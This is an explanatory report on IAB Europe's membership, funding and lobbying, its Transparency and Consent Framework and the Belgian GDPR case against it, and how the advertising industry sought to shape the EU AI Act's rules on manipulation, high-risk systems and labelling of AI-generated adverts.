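# IAB Europe and the advertising industry's lobbying on the EU AI Act

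## IAB Europe, its members and money, and its consent system

IAB Europe (Interactive Advertising Bureau Europe) is the trade association that represents the digital advertising industry to European Union institutions. Its office is on the Rond-Point Schuman in Brussels. Besides lobbying on EU law, it runs the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a standard that websites use to record visitors' privacy choices and pass them to advertising companies. Much of what its members sell depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, and on software that decides in a fraction of a second which advert to show. The association therefore has a stake in both the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

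IAB Europe estimated that advertising brings European online content and services €97 billion a year. The estimate appears in *Towards an Inclusive, Safe, and Innovative Digital Europe*, the association's paper of principles for the EU institutions that took office in 2024. The paper names the AI Act as one of eight EU laws that affect the advertising business.

### Members and board

IAB Europe dates itself to 1998, although its *About Us* page also describes its former chairman, Constantine Kamaras, as a co-founder in 2002. Its members are national advertising associations, most of them called IAB, and companies that join directly. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), which it filed as a signatory of the EU's code on disinformation, IAB Europe counted 25 national associations with more than 5,000 members among them. That figure shows IAB Europe's reach, but these advertisers, agencies, publishers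 and technology firms belong to the national associations, and few of them are likely to have contributed to any given position paper.

Half of the board's 20 seats go to national associations, including those of two countries outside the EU, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The other ten go to companies. For the term that began in May 2025, IAB Europe (2025) named Google, Microsoft Advertising, the publishers Axel Springer and Bertelsmann, the advertising agency group GroupM, and five firms that sell online advertising technology: The Trade Desk, Magnite, PubMatic, Index Exchange and DoubleVerify. That September, the board chose Reyes Justribó of IAB Spain as chair and Rhys Nölke of Bertelsmann as vice-chair, and IAB Europe (2025) announced that a Google manager would join the small executive committee that advises the chief executive. The chief executive, Townsend Feehan, previously represented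 Microsoft on the board.

Meta, Amazon and the French advertising company Criteo have no seat there. A separate board oversees the TCF, and its new line-up, which IAB Europe (2026) announced in July 2026, includes Amazon Ads, Criteo, Google, Axel Springer and the Nordic publisher Schibsted. Meta has a looser link through Facebook, which the biographies of IAB Europe's board members mention as a member of IAB Ireland.

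The American IAB and IAB Tech Lab have similar names to IAB Europe, but neither speaks for it in Brussels, and a demand from the American IAB is not evidence of what IAB Europe asked for. The American IAB is older, founded in 1996, and has its own board, which includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Pulse 2.0's *IAB Names NBCUniversal's Alison Levin As 2026 Board Chair*. In its annual report, IAB (2026) described a board of directors for AI, a committee on AI in advertising and a series of handbooks for members. IAB Tech Lab writes technical standards, including OpenRTB, the common format for advertising auctions.

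### Money and lobbying

Little about IAB Europe's income is public. Apart from membership fees, it earns money from the TCF. According to AdExchanger's *The TCF*, a trade-press report from February 2022, consent management platforms (the companies that supply cookie banners) paid $1,200 a year to take part, and the Belgian data protection authority estimated that such fees brought in a little over $1 million a year. Reaching that total would take more than 800 payers at $1,200 each, so the estimate may also include fees from advertising companies in the framework.

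Organisations declare what they spend on influencing EU policy in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts' *Interactive Advertising Bureau Europe (IAB Europe)*, a copy of the association's register entry as it stood in September 2021, lists lobbying costs of between €300,000 and €399,999 for 2019. IAB Europe declared two lobbyists, equivalent to one full-time post, and already included AI among its interests. LobbyFacts counted 20 meetings with the European Commission. The association's website now lists 21 people, three of them in public policy, including Nina Hamann, who leads on AI policy. Dimitris Beis, a data analyst, runs a working group on AI for the members.

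The count of 20 meetings almost certainly understates how much contact took place. Kergueno (2025) explains in *New data, more corporate access*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, that the Commission used to disclose only the meetings of commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general. It extended the requirement to all managers in December 2024. An association that mostly talks to the officials who draft a law would have had few of its meetings disclosed before then.

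The sum IAB Europe declared is tiny compared with the rest of the digital industry's spending. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, add up the industry's entries in the register every two years. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, gives their totals as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Meta alone accounted for €10 million a year in the latest count, at least 25 times what IAB Europe declared for 2019. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the same research put the industry's lobbyists at 890 full-time posts, up from 699 in 2023.

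IAB Europe's 2019 figure is between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of the 2021 total. The register's spending bands barely affect that ratio, since the error is less than €100,000. They matter more when tracking one small association over time, because its spending could grow by a third, from €300,000 to €399,999, without changing its band. The ratio also compares different years, and the totals depend on what each organisation chose to declare. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) cites FoodDrinkEurope, the food industry's association, which declared under €300,000 in lobbying costs on a turnover of €5.4 million. The Observatory is a critic of industry, but its complaint that the register is weakly enforced applies to every entry.

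A bigger gap is the lobbying that members do under their own names. Google and Microsoft file their own entries. National associations also lobby in Brussels. Lobbying.ie, Ireland's lobbying register, lists meetings in which IAB Ireland told Irish members of the European Parliament how much personalised advertising matters to Irish business. Emma Ascroft of Yahoo, a member of IAB Ireland's policy council, attended several of them. She is also vice-chair of the committee that shapes IAB Europe's lobbying strategy, according to IAB Europe's *European Policy in Digital Advertising*.

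### How a programmatic auction works

Most of these companies make their money from programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells advertising space, often through an auction held while a page loads. Suppose a reader in Lyon opens a newspaper's website. The site's consent management platform checks whether she has already made a privacy choice and shows her the cookie banner if she has not. The newspaper then offers its advertising slot through a supply-side platform, such as Magnite or PubMatic, which sells space for publishers.

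The supply-side platform sends out a bid request in the OpenRTB format. The request describes the page, the ad slot and her device, and includes the record of her consent. It can also include an IP address, an approximate location and an identifier that other companies use to recognise her browser.

Many demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers, receive the request at once. Each platform profiles the user by looking up the identifier in its own data or in data from brokers. It may find that the user has been looking at running shoes and is probably a woman in her thirties. SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* (2024) mentions location, age, search history and recent purchases as examples of the data involved.

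The platform uses machine learning to work out its bid. A model trained on earlier auctions estimates how likely she is to click or buy. If a shoe shop values a sale at €40 and the model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that she will buy, showing her the advert is worth €0.004, or €4 per thousand showings, and the platform can bid up to that amount. The highest bid normally wins, the advert appears, and whether she clicks becomes new training data.

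Her consent affects the price, since a platform that isn't allowed to use her profile has less reason to bid high. AdExchanger noted that the consent record goes to every buying platform that evaluates the offer, including those that never buy the slot.

The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (October 2026) found that much of the innovation in online advertising had moved away from the aims of EU law on privacy, user safety and fairness, and warned that the growing use of AI could make this worse.

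### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Systems for a longer list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are classed as high-risk and carry duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer. The Act also requires transparency, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or when a machine made or altered what they are looking at. Other uses face hardly any new obligations, though makers of general-purpose models have their own rules.

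The AI Act does not name advertising auctions, so how the Act classifies bidding software depends on how one reads its prohibitions and its high-risk list. The GDPR, by contrast, has applied to the data in the auctions since 2018, and IAB Europe's longest legal fight has been over that law.

### How the TCF records and passes on a choice

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, before it uses personal data, and the ePrivacy rules require consent for most cookies. A newspaper can ask its readers for consent, but the hundreds of companies involved in advertising on its website have no contact with those readers. IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) lets them all share one consent banner.

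IAB Europe opened registration for its consent system in April 2018, weeks before the GDPR took effect. The system centres on a file called the Global Vendor List, which IAB Europe publishes every Thursday. In October 2026 it held 953 companies, or vendors. *Global Vendor List* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the file works. Each vendor has a permanent number. The system defines 11 purposes, from storing information on a device to building an advertising profile. For each purpose it pursues, a vendor declares whether it relies on consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that allows some uses of data without asking first. Users cannot refuse three additional special purposes, such as preventing fraud.

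When the reader in Lyon clicks on the banner, the consent management platform records her choices in a coded line of characters called the TC String. The string is in effect a row of yes-or-no entries for purposes and vendors, plus the version number of the vendor list she saw. A vendor that receives the string must check that it appears in that version. If it joined the list a week later, the banner did not show her its name, and it cannot claim her consent. Before passing her data to a partner, the vendor must also check whether that partner has a legal basis.

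The system relies on whoever writes the consent string to be honest. AdExchanger observed that an employee of a publisher or consent platform could forge a string, and that nobody further along could tell, either during the auction or afterwards. The Digital Omnibus proposes a consent signal that users would set once in their browser, which would replace part of what the consent banner does.

IAB Tech Lab maintains the technical specification. IAB Europe sets the policies, keeps the list and checks that participants follow the rules. It has always said that it offers a standard and handles no personal data itself, but the Belgian authority disagreed.

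### The Belgian case, 2019 to 2026

The Belgian Data Protection Authority began receiving complaints about IAB Europe in 2019. It announced its decision in February 2022 in *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022). The authority held that the TC String counts as personal data. It also considered IAB Europe a joint controller, the GDPR's term for someone who decides together with others why and how to use personal data. In its view, IAB Europe's responsibility covered both the strings and what advertising companies later did based on them, including personalised advertising.

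The infringements largely followed from that finding. IAB Europe did not consider itself a controller and lacked the legal basis that a controller needs. It also had no data protection officer and had not assessed the framework's impact on privacy. Linklaters' *GDPR fine sends shockwaves across the adtech industry* adds that the authority objected to the possibility of "false consent" and to the lack of audits. The authority fined the association €250,000, against a theoretical maximum of at least €20 million, and gave it two months to present a plan for correcting the infringements.

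IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In September 2022 the court criticised the authority for careless fact-finding and asked the EU Court of Justice whether the TC String is personal data and whether IAB Europe is a joint controller.

The Court of Justice answered in March 2024, in case C-604/22, that a TC String is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address and so identify the person. This applies even though IAB Europe cannot make the link on its own, provided that it has reasonable means of doing so with information its members must supply. On the second question, the Court held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller for the creation and use of the strings, because it influences that process for its own ends and sets binding rules for it. Its responsibility does not extend automatically to the advertising that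 follows. The Court left the judges in Brussels to check the facts.

Each side interpreted the ruling in its own favour. ICCL's *European Court of Justice finds IAB Europe responsible* (2024), from an Irish civil liberties group on the complainants' side, described IAB Europe as responsible for consent pop-ups on almost every website. IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) answered both questions about the string with "Yes, if certain circumstances are met", and disputed one of the facts the Court had relied on, that members must accept the TCF to join. It also warned that such a broad interpretation of "controller" would discourage other bodies from setting standards.

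The Market Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. It agreed with the authority that the string is personal data and that IAB Europe shares responsibility, as a joint controller, for how the TCF handles users' preferences. It rejected the authority's view that the association is also a controller for what happens entirely within the OpenRTB auction. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the 2022 decision for procedural reasons but confirmed the fine.

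That odd combination allowed the two sides to describe the ruling very differently. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed it as having annulled the decision and confirmed IAB Europe's "limited role", but did not mention that the fine still stood. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, wrote in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court "did not annul the DPA's decision". By their account, it struck out three points. On two of them, the authority's reasoning had gaps, which the judges filled themselves before reaching the same conclusion. The third concerned OpenRTB, which the complainants had never raised.

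The lawyers' reading of the ruling on the strings is more convincing, even though the authority itself speaks of an annulment. The court found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the strings. It rejected the argument that IAB Europe was only a small sector organisation offering a standard, partly because Microsoft and Google sat on its board. IAB Europe did win a valuable point on the processing that comes after the string, because the money is in the advertising. But the passages that Debusseré and Roex translate show that it won on narrower grounds than IAB Europe's statement suggests. The authority had asserted that IAB Europe was responsible for OpenRTB without demonstrating it, so a later case with better evidence might end differently.

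The authority had approved the corrective plan in January 2023, before the Court of Justice ruled, and some of the plan's measures assumed that IAB Europe was also responsible for the later advertising. The Market Court annulled the approval in January 2026, so the process had to start again. The judges also found that the authority had not given IAB Europe a hearing, as IAB Europe (2026) reported, and they rejected a separate appeal by the complainants, who had wanted to take part in the procedure.

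PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* called the ruling a "significant vindication". But the ruling left the findings about the TC String and the fine untouched, and it did not settle whether the TCF as websites now use it complies with the GDPR. The 2022 decision concerned version 2.0 of the framework. IAB Europe has changed the framework since then, partly in line with the plan, and from version 2.2 onwards vendors can no longer rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. The authority has to decide on the plan again and had not done so by late July 2026, according to *Belgian Market Court Voids TCF Action Plan* by Secure Privacy, which sells consent software. Advertising technology is among the authority's enforcement priorities until 2028.

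## Targeted advertising in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, 2020 to 2025

While the Belgian authority was investigating the TCF, campaigners in Brussels wanted the EU to ban advertising based on tracking people, which they called "surveillance advertising". They saw an opportunity in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms that the Commission proposed in December 2020 and the EU adopted in October 2022. The industry repeated many of its arguments against a ban in the debate on the AI Act, which ran from 2020 to 2024.

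### The attempt to ban targeted advertising

In September 2020, before there was a draft law, IAB Europe (2020) told the Commission that advertising supplied over 81 per cent of the digital revenue of European newspapers and magazines, and that journalism would suffer if this income fell. It argued that the GDPR already governed the use of data in advertising, and listed more than a dozen rights that people have under that law. It also said that profiling benefited consumers, because they saw more relevant adverts and fewer repeats. It warned that prescriptive rules would stifle innovation and quickly become outdated.

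The revenue figure includes contextual advertising, which a ban on profiling would not have affected, so it does not measure how much publishers would have lost. IAB Europe also cited a 2017 survey in which 83 per cent of people preferred free sites with adverts to paying for sites without them, but the choice campaigners were proposing was between adverts based on a profile and adverts based on the page. Later events weakened the argument from the GDPR most. IAB Europe had presented the TCF as the industry's way of complying, and 17 months later the Belgian authority ruled against it.

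By early 2022 the DSA had reached the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission settle the text of a law. Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 7 March 2022* (2022), an industry bulletin, reported that 72 organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, had written to the governments asking for a ban on using sensitive data to target adverts and on dark patterns (designs that trick or push people into a choice). The Civil Liberties Union for Europe called for an end to all targeted advertising because it considered the underlying mass collection of data a violation of privacy.

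National associations lobbied in their own countries. Publishers who belong to IAB Ireland met an Irish senator to describe how a ban would damage their services.

The DSA's rules on sensitive data were roughly what the 72 organisations had asked for. Article 26 bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. Article 28 bars them from showing profiling-based adverts to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Platforms must also tell users who paid for an advert and the main criteria used to target it.

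Profiling adults based on their shopping or browsing remained legal, subject to the GDPR. The two bans also apply only to online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish content supplied by their users. A newspaper that publishes its own articles is not a platform, even if readers can comment underneath. The auction for the reader in Lyon therefore falls outside both bans, as does much of the business of the advertising technology firms on IAB Europe's board.

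IAB Europe later used the DSA as an argument against further legislation. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, its principles for the 2024–2029 term asked policymakers to focus on implementing existing rules, including the DSA, before considering new ones. IAB Europe (2025) made the same argument in its October response on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that may cover dark patterns and unfair personalisation. By then it cited the GDPR, the DSA and consumer law together as the reason not to add advertising rules, whereas in 2020 it had cited the GDPR.

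### Who lobbied on the AI Act

The Commission consulted on a White Paper on AI in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Web searches found no response from IAB Europe to the White Paper and no feedback on the proposal, so it is unclear what the association asked for at either stage, although the Commission's consultation archive may hold a submission. IAB Europe did publish papers on related laws, including one on the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices (IAB Europe, 2022). It may have considered the AI Act a lower priority, or left the work to members and other associations.

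On the advertising side, the best-documented position is that of FEDMA, the European federation for data-driven marketing. In its answer to the White Paper, FEDMA listed real-time bidding among the uses of AI that offered marketers new opportunities, and it wanted new obligations only for high-risk applications. It saw "no high risks" in machine learning for marketing, but conceded elsewhere in the answer that advertising tools that rely on sensitive data "may be high risk".

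FEDMA based its argument on guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy regulators. The board considers that targeted advertising usually has no legal or similarly significant effect on people, and gives the example of a fashion advert aimed at women in Brussels aged 25 to 35. FEDMA mentioned only in a footnote that, according to the board, the effect may be significant if, for instance, the profiling is intrusive or the advertiser uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities.

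The large technology companies lobbied through other groups. DOT Europe (2021), whose 21 members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, wanted the high-risk rules to apply only to dangerous and harmful applications. In July 2023, CCIA Europe, another technology association, gave the negotiators 12 recommendations in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). Two months later, in DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), several associations warned of disproportionate effects on European businesses and consumers. DOT Europe's summary does not name the signatories, so it is not evidence of IAB Europe's view. Google and Microsoft had seats on IAB Europe's board and also belonged to DOT Europe, so they could pursue the same interests without IAB Europe taking a position.

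### The definition of AI

The Commission's proposal defined AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex, which included machine learning but also statistical methods that much ordinary software uses. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology association, called the definition too wide, and BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, made the same complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021). DOT Europe asked the EU to exclude purely statistical systems. AIM (2022), which represents brand owners, feared legal uncertainty for AI developers and users. FEDMA warned during the trilogue that companies might face "retroactive" costs for their software already on the market.

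The Council proposed changes to the definition of AI before Parliament did. Its first compromise text tried to distinguish AI more clearly from other information technology, according to *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. By December 2022, the Council's definition covered systems that infer how to achieve objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Parliament preferred wording close to the OECD's, without a list of techniques.

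The final definition combines the two. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 29*, it covers any machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The industry had won its general argument that ordinary software should not count as AI, but this made little difference to programmatic advertising. A model trained on past auctions to predict whether a reader will buy running shoes is AI under every version of the definition. The narrower wording matters more for simple tools, such as a fixed rule that limits each person to seeing the same advert three times a day.

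FEDMA tried again when the Commission consulted on guidelines in late 2024. FEDMA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* asked the Commission to interpret autonomy, adaptiveness and inference as involving learning from data or adjusting to new information. That interpretation would have been narrower than the Act, which makes adaptiveness after deployment optional and covers some logic-based systems that do not learn.

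### Manipulation and the advertising recital

The Commission's draft of Article 5 prohibited manipulative systems that either use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour or exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both bans applied only to systems likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought the draft's ban on manipulative AI would achieve little. They found the Commission's own examples far-fetched: an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers working longer than is safe, and a talking doll that encourages a child to take dangerous risks. They argued that harm can build up gradually, without any single event being serious enough to prove. The draft also required intent, which few sellers would admit to. And they asked who would be responsible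 if one company classified people and another used the classification to harm them.

The final text deals with some of this criticism. Article 5 now covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and vulnerabilities due to a person's social or economic situation. It applies even when distorting behaviour is only a system's effect and not its objective. Financial harm and harm that accumulates over time both count, but the harm must be significant, and most adverts fall well short of that threshold. Responsibility is also particularly hard to assign in an auction, where a data broker might label someone a heavy gambler and a separate buying platform might bid based on that label.

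The industry wanted assurance that Article 5 would not reach normal marketing. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, now provides it. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no such wording. By December 2022 the Council had added a sentence to the recital on manipulation, under which common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Parliament's 2023 version contained a similar sentence that gave advertising as an example. The negotiators merged the two sentences, and the final Recital 29 protects "common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in the field of advertising", provided that they comply with the applicable law.

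It is unclear who first suggested the sentence. The Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies of the Council each redrafted parts of the Act (Council of the EU, *Fourth Presidency compromise text*, 2022), and a government or a lobbyist could have proposed it at several points. FEDMA supported it. In *AI Act*, its comparison of the three negotiating texts, FEDMA credited Parliament with the idea and asked for wording that couldn't be read as treating legitimate AI marketing as manipulation. It apparently missed that the Council already had a similar sentence, because its table reproduced a different recital in the Council's column. Since Parliament and the Council were both in favour, the sentence can't have been hard to agree on.

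CCIA Europe also warned against banning legitimate practices, but its examples were voice assistants and systems that wake drowsy drivers, not advertising. IAB Europe is not known to have requested the sentence.

The recital offers limited protection. It imposes no duties, cannot override Article 5, and covers only practices that are already lawful. The last condition matters given the outcome of the Belgian case, because a company that profiles people without a valid legal basis under the GDPR cannot rely on the recital.

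The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 followed the recital. They treat personalised advertising as not inherently manipulative, so long as it doesn't use the prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. One example of a prohibited practice is using AI to target adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in serious financial difficulty.

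FEDMA had asked the Commission to go further and apply each prohibition only where there was intent or gross negligence, although the legislators had deliberately included systems that distort behaviour even when nobody intends it. It also asked the Commission to clearly exclude marketing segmentation from the ban on social scoring. The guidelines exclude targeted commercial advertising from that ban, but only if it uses relevant data, complies with other EU law and does not lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

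Industry groups and their critics agree that consumer law already covers many of the same practices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft bans resembled the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which already prohibits practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, and concluded that the bans added little. The industry concludes that no further rules are needed. Alliance Digitale, the French digital marketing association, described the directive as "still fit for purpose" in its *Digital Fairness Act Position paper* (2025), but admitted that enforcement was inconsistent and often insufficient.

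That admission weakens the industry's argument, because a law that nobody enforces does little for people whom adverts have manipulated. But Article 5 is still not a good substitute. The directive, unlike Article 5, does not require significant harm, so regulators will usually find consumer law easier to use against an ordinary misleading advert. The AI Act's ban carries higher fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but covers far fewer cases.

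### When an advert is high-risk

The Commission's draft of the AI Act treated every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to cover only listed systems that pose a significant risk, and to make companies that claimed an exemption notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. CCIA Europe liked both proposals for narrowing the category but strongly opposed the compulsory notification.

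Under the final Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Providers decide this themselves, then document their reasoning and register the system. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, a rule that appeared in none of the three negotiating texts. The rule applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so it does not make all profiling high-risk.

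Suppose an advertising technology company sells the same targeting system for three campaigns. For each one, the system profiles people from their browsing and predicts who will respond.

| Advert | Use listed in Annex III | Effect of the profiling rule | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new car | None | None, since the use is not listed | Not high-risk |
| A job vacancy | Placing targeted job adverts | Rules out an exemption | High-risk |
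| A party's election campaign | Influencing how people vote | Rules out an exemption | Probably high-risk |

The car advert may still raise problems under the GDPR, and Article 5 applies to it as to everything else. The job advert is the clearest case because the Act explicitly lists targeted job adverts. Software that shows engineering vacancies mainly to men can exclude women before anyone has applied.

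It is less certain whether Annex III covers the election advert. The annex includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or people's voting behaviour, but exempts tools whose output voters are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign. A company could argue that its system produces only a bid, which no voter sees. That argument looks weak if the system also selects which message each voter gets. A separate EU law on political advertising also restricts such targeting.

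CCIA Europe had cited the law on political advertising when it asked negotiators to delete the election entry. They kept the entry, with the exemption for organisational tools, but granted CCIA Europe's other request, to drop the recommender systems of very large social media platforms from the list. IAB Europe had a different concern about the law on political advertising. In its *Political Ads Information note* (2022), it feared that the definitions would cover adverts that people normally regard as commercial. For example, they could cover an electric car advert shown during a referendum on banning petrol engines. Under the AI Act, the treatment of the system used for that advert would depend on whether it was intended to affect votes or to sell cars.

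Intention also matters for the job advert, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. If the company in the example forbade customers to use its system for vacancies, an employer who did so anyway would take on the provider's duties. If the company advertised the system as suitable for recruitment, it would have those duties itself.

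In July 2025, IAB Europe's AI working group wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Europe's Digital Advertising Frontier* (Wakefield, 2025) that most uses of AI in digital advertising are not high-risk and that the sector is therefore largely outside the Act's "immediate scope". Most uses are indeed not high-risk, since most adverts sell ordinary goods and services, but the conclusion about scope goes too far. A system that isn't high-risk is still subject to Article 5 and, in some cases, to the Act's transparency rules. Even if most of their adverts are not high-risk, companies whose software handles every kind of advert must either meet the high-risk requirements for job and election campaigns or keep those campaigns off the system.

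Others in the industry did not mention elections. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that Nathalie Laneret of Criteo told its 2024 conference that targeted job adverts were the only high-risk advertising. Kai Zenner, an aide to the German MEP Axel Voss, said there that negotiators had dropped the concerns about political adverts because a more specific law was coming, but Annex III still contains the election entry.

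Trade reporting has sometimes overstated how much ad targeting the Act treats as high-risk. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* suggested that tools may be high-risk if they use employment history or financial data for targeting. But apart from biometrics, the high-risk list depends mainly on a system's purpose, not the data it uses. A system that uses income data to find likely car buyers, for example, is not assessing their creditworthiness. A billboard that reads the emotions of passers-by from their faces would be high-risk whatever it advertised. The EU has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, so companies have longer to prepare for such cases than the Act first allowed.

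## Labels on AI-generated advertising, 2025 to 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency, affects many more adverts than the high-risk rules, because it applies whatever the advert is selling. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when certain kinds of realistic images, sound and video in their adverts come from AI. A year earlier, IAB Europe had argued that such labels might be unnecessary and even counterproductive.

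### What Article 50 requires

The provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The provider can, for example, hide a watermark in a picture or add signed metadata to the file. Separately, anyone who uses AI professionally (a "deployer") to make a deepfake must tell viewers or listeners that it is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark for this, because people cannot see it.

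The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday meaning. It covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that look like existing people, things, places or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". An AI-generated picture of a handbag can therefore be a deepfake. The definition excludes text, but deployers must disclose that text is AI-written if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to Lewis Silkin's *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026), routine advertising copy generally falls outside this rule if it makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

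For deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, the deployer need only disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work. The law firm Härting's *Transparenzpflichten in der KI-Verordnung* summarises where each notice goes under the EU's code of practice. An ordinary image needs a label that people can see without clicking, and an audio clip needs an audible cue at the start. For a work of art or fiction, a notice in the opening or closing credits may be enough.

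The AI omnibus introduced a grace period to 2 December 2026, but it did not delay advertisers' duty to label deepfakes. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the grace period loosely enough to suggest that it also covered deployers. The law firms Gleiss Lutz, in *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, and Faegre Drinker (2026) limit it to machine-readable marking, and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

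### IAB Europe's case against labels

IAB Europe's AI working group set out its position in the July 2025 white paper that described most advertising as outside the Act's "immediate scope". Wakefield thanks eight contributors: Google, Meta, WPP Media, Criteo, Verve, Adform, Scope3 and the German digital economy association BVDW. The paper's examples of AI in advertising come from five of them. Google's Performance Max generates adverts and bids for advertising space, and Adform's software recommends changes to a campaign. The other examples are WPP Media's bidding algorithms, Criteo's sponsored products and a contextual targeting service owned by Verve. The paper is good evidence of what the contributors wanted, but they all had a stake in whether the Act covered advertising.

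The paper warns that Article 50 may be too broad or unclear. It argues that AI-generated content in adverts is often clearly fictional and under human supervision, so labels may be unnecessary. It says too many labels could cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing them, and an "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that anything without a label is true. IAB Europe therefore wanted the labelling duty to depend on context and risk. The paper's only source for this passage is a May 2025 discussion paper by ZAW, the German advertising federation.

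The Act already dealt with part of this complaint, since its definition of a deepfake excludes content that nobody would take for real. The point about human supervision is weaker. Human review can exempt text from labelling but not images, and a person's approval doesn't make an image less misleading.

Web searches found no response from IAB Europe to the Commission's consultations on the code or the guidelines, although it may have sent one. Its name is also missing from the two joint letters that broadcasters and technology companies sent in the summer of 2026.

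### What the evidence on labels supports

The phrase "implied truth effect" comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand showed more than 5,000 online participants a mixture of true and false headlines. For one group, some false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them, while a control group saw no warnings. The first group rated the remaining false headlines as slightly more accurate than the control group did. In a second experiment, with about 1,600 people, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared.

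Those warnings marked stories as probably false, whereas an AI label only indicates how a picture was made and can appear on an honest advert. The experiments did not involve adverts, so it is unclear whether the effect would apply to them.

Even if it does, this is an odd argument for exempting adverts. The effect arises when some content is labelled and similar content is not, and an exemption would leave more AI-generated pictures unlabelled. The argument is stronger in the case of fraud, because fraudsters will not label their fakes whatever the law requires, and an unlabelled fake may look more genuine if honest companies label everything.

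Banner blindness, in which people stop noticing labels, is plausible, and the Commission warns about it in its guidelines. *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the second version of the American IAB's disclosure framework relies on a finding from New York University's business school that disclosing the use of generative AI cut an advert's click-through rate by 31.5 per cent. The American IAB cites this figure against blanket labelling, but it suggests that people do notice the labels, since they would not otherwise click less because of them. Both effects could still occur at different times, if labels put people off while they are new and go unnoticed once they are everywhere.

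The fall in clicks shows how much traffic an advertiser may lose by labelling an advert. Lawmakers would need to know whether the label wrongly put people off an honest advert or gave them information they wanted before deciding, and click-through rates cannot distinguish between the two.

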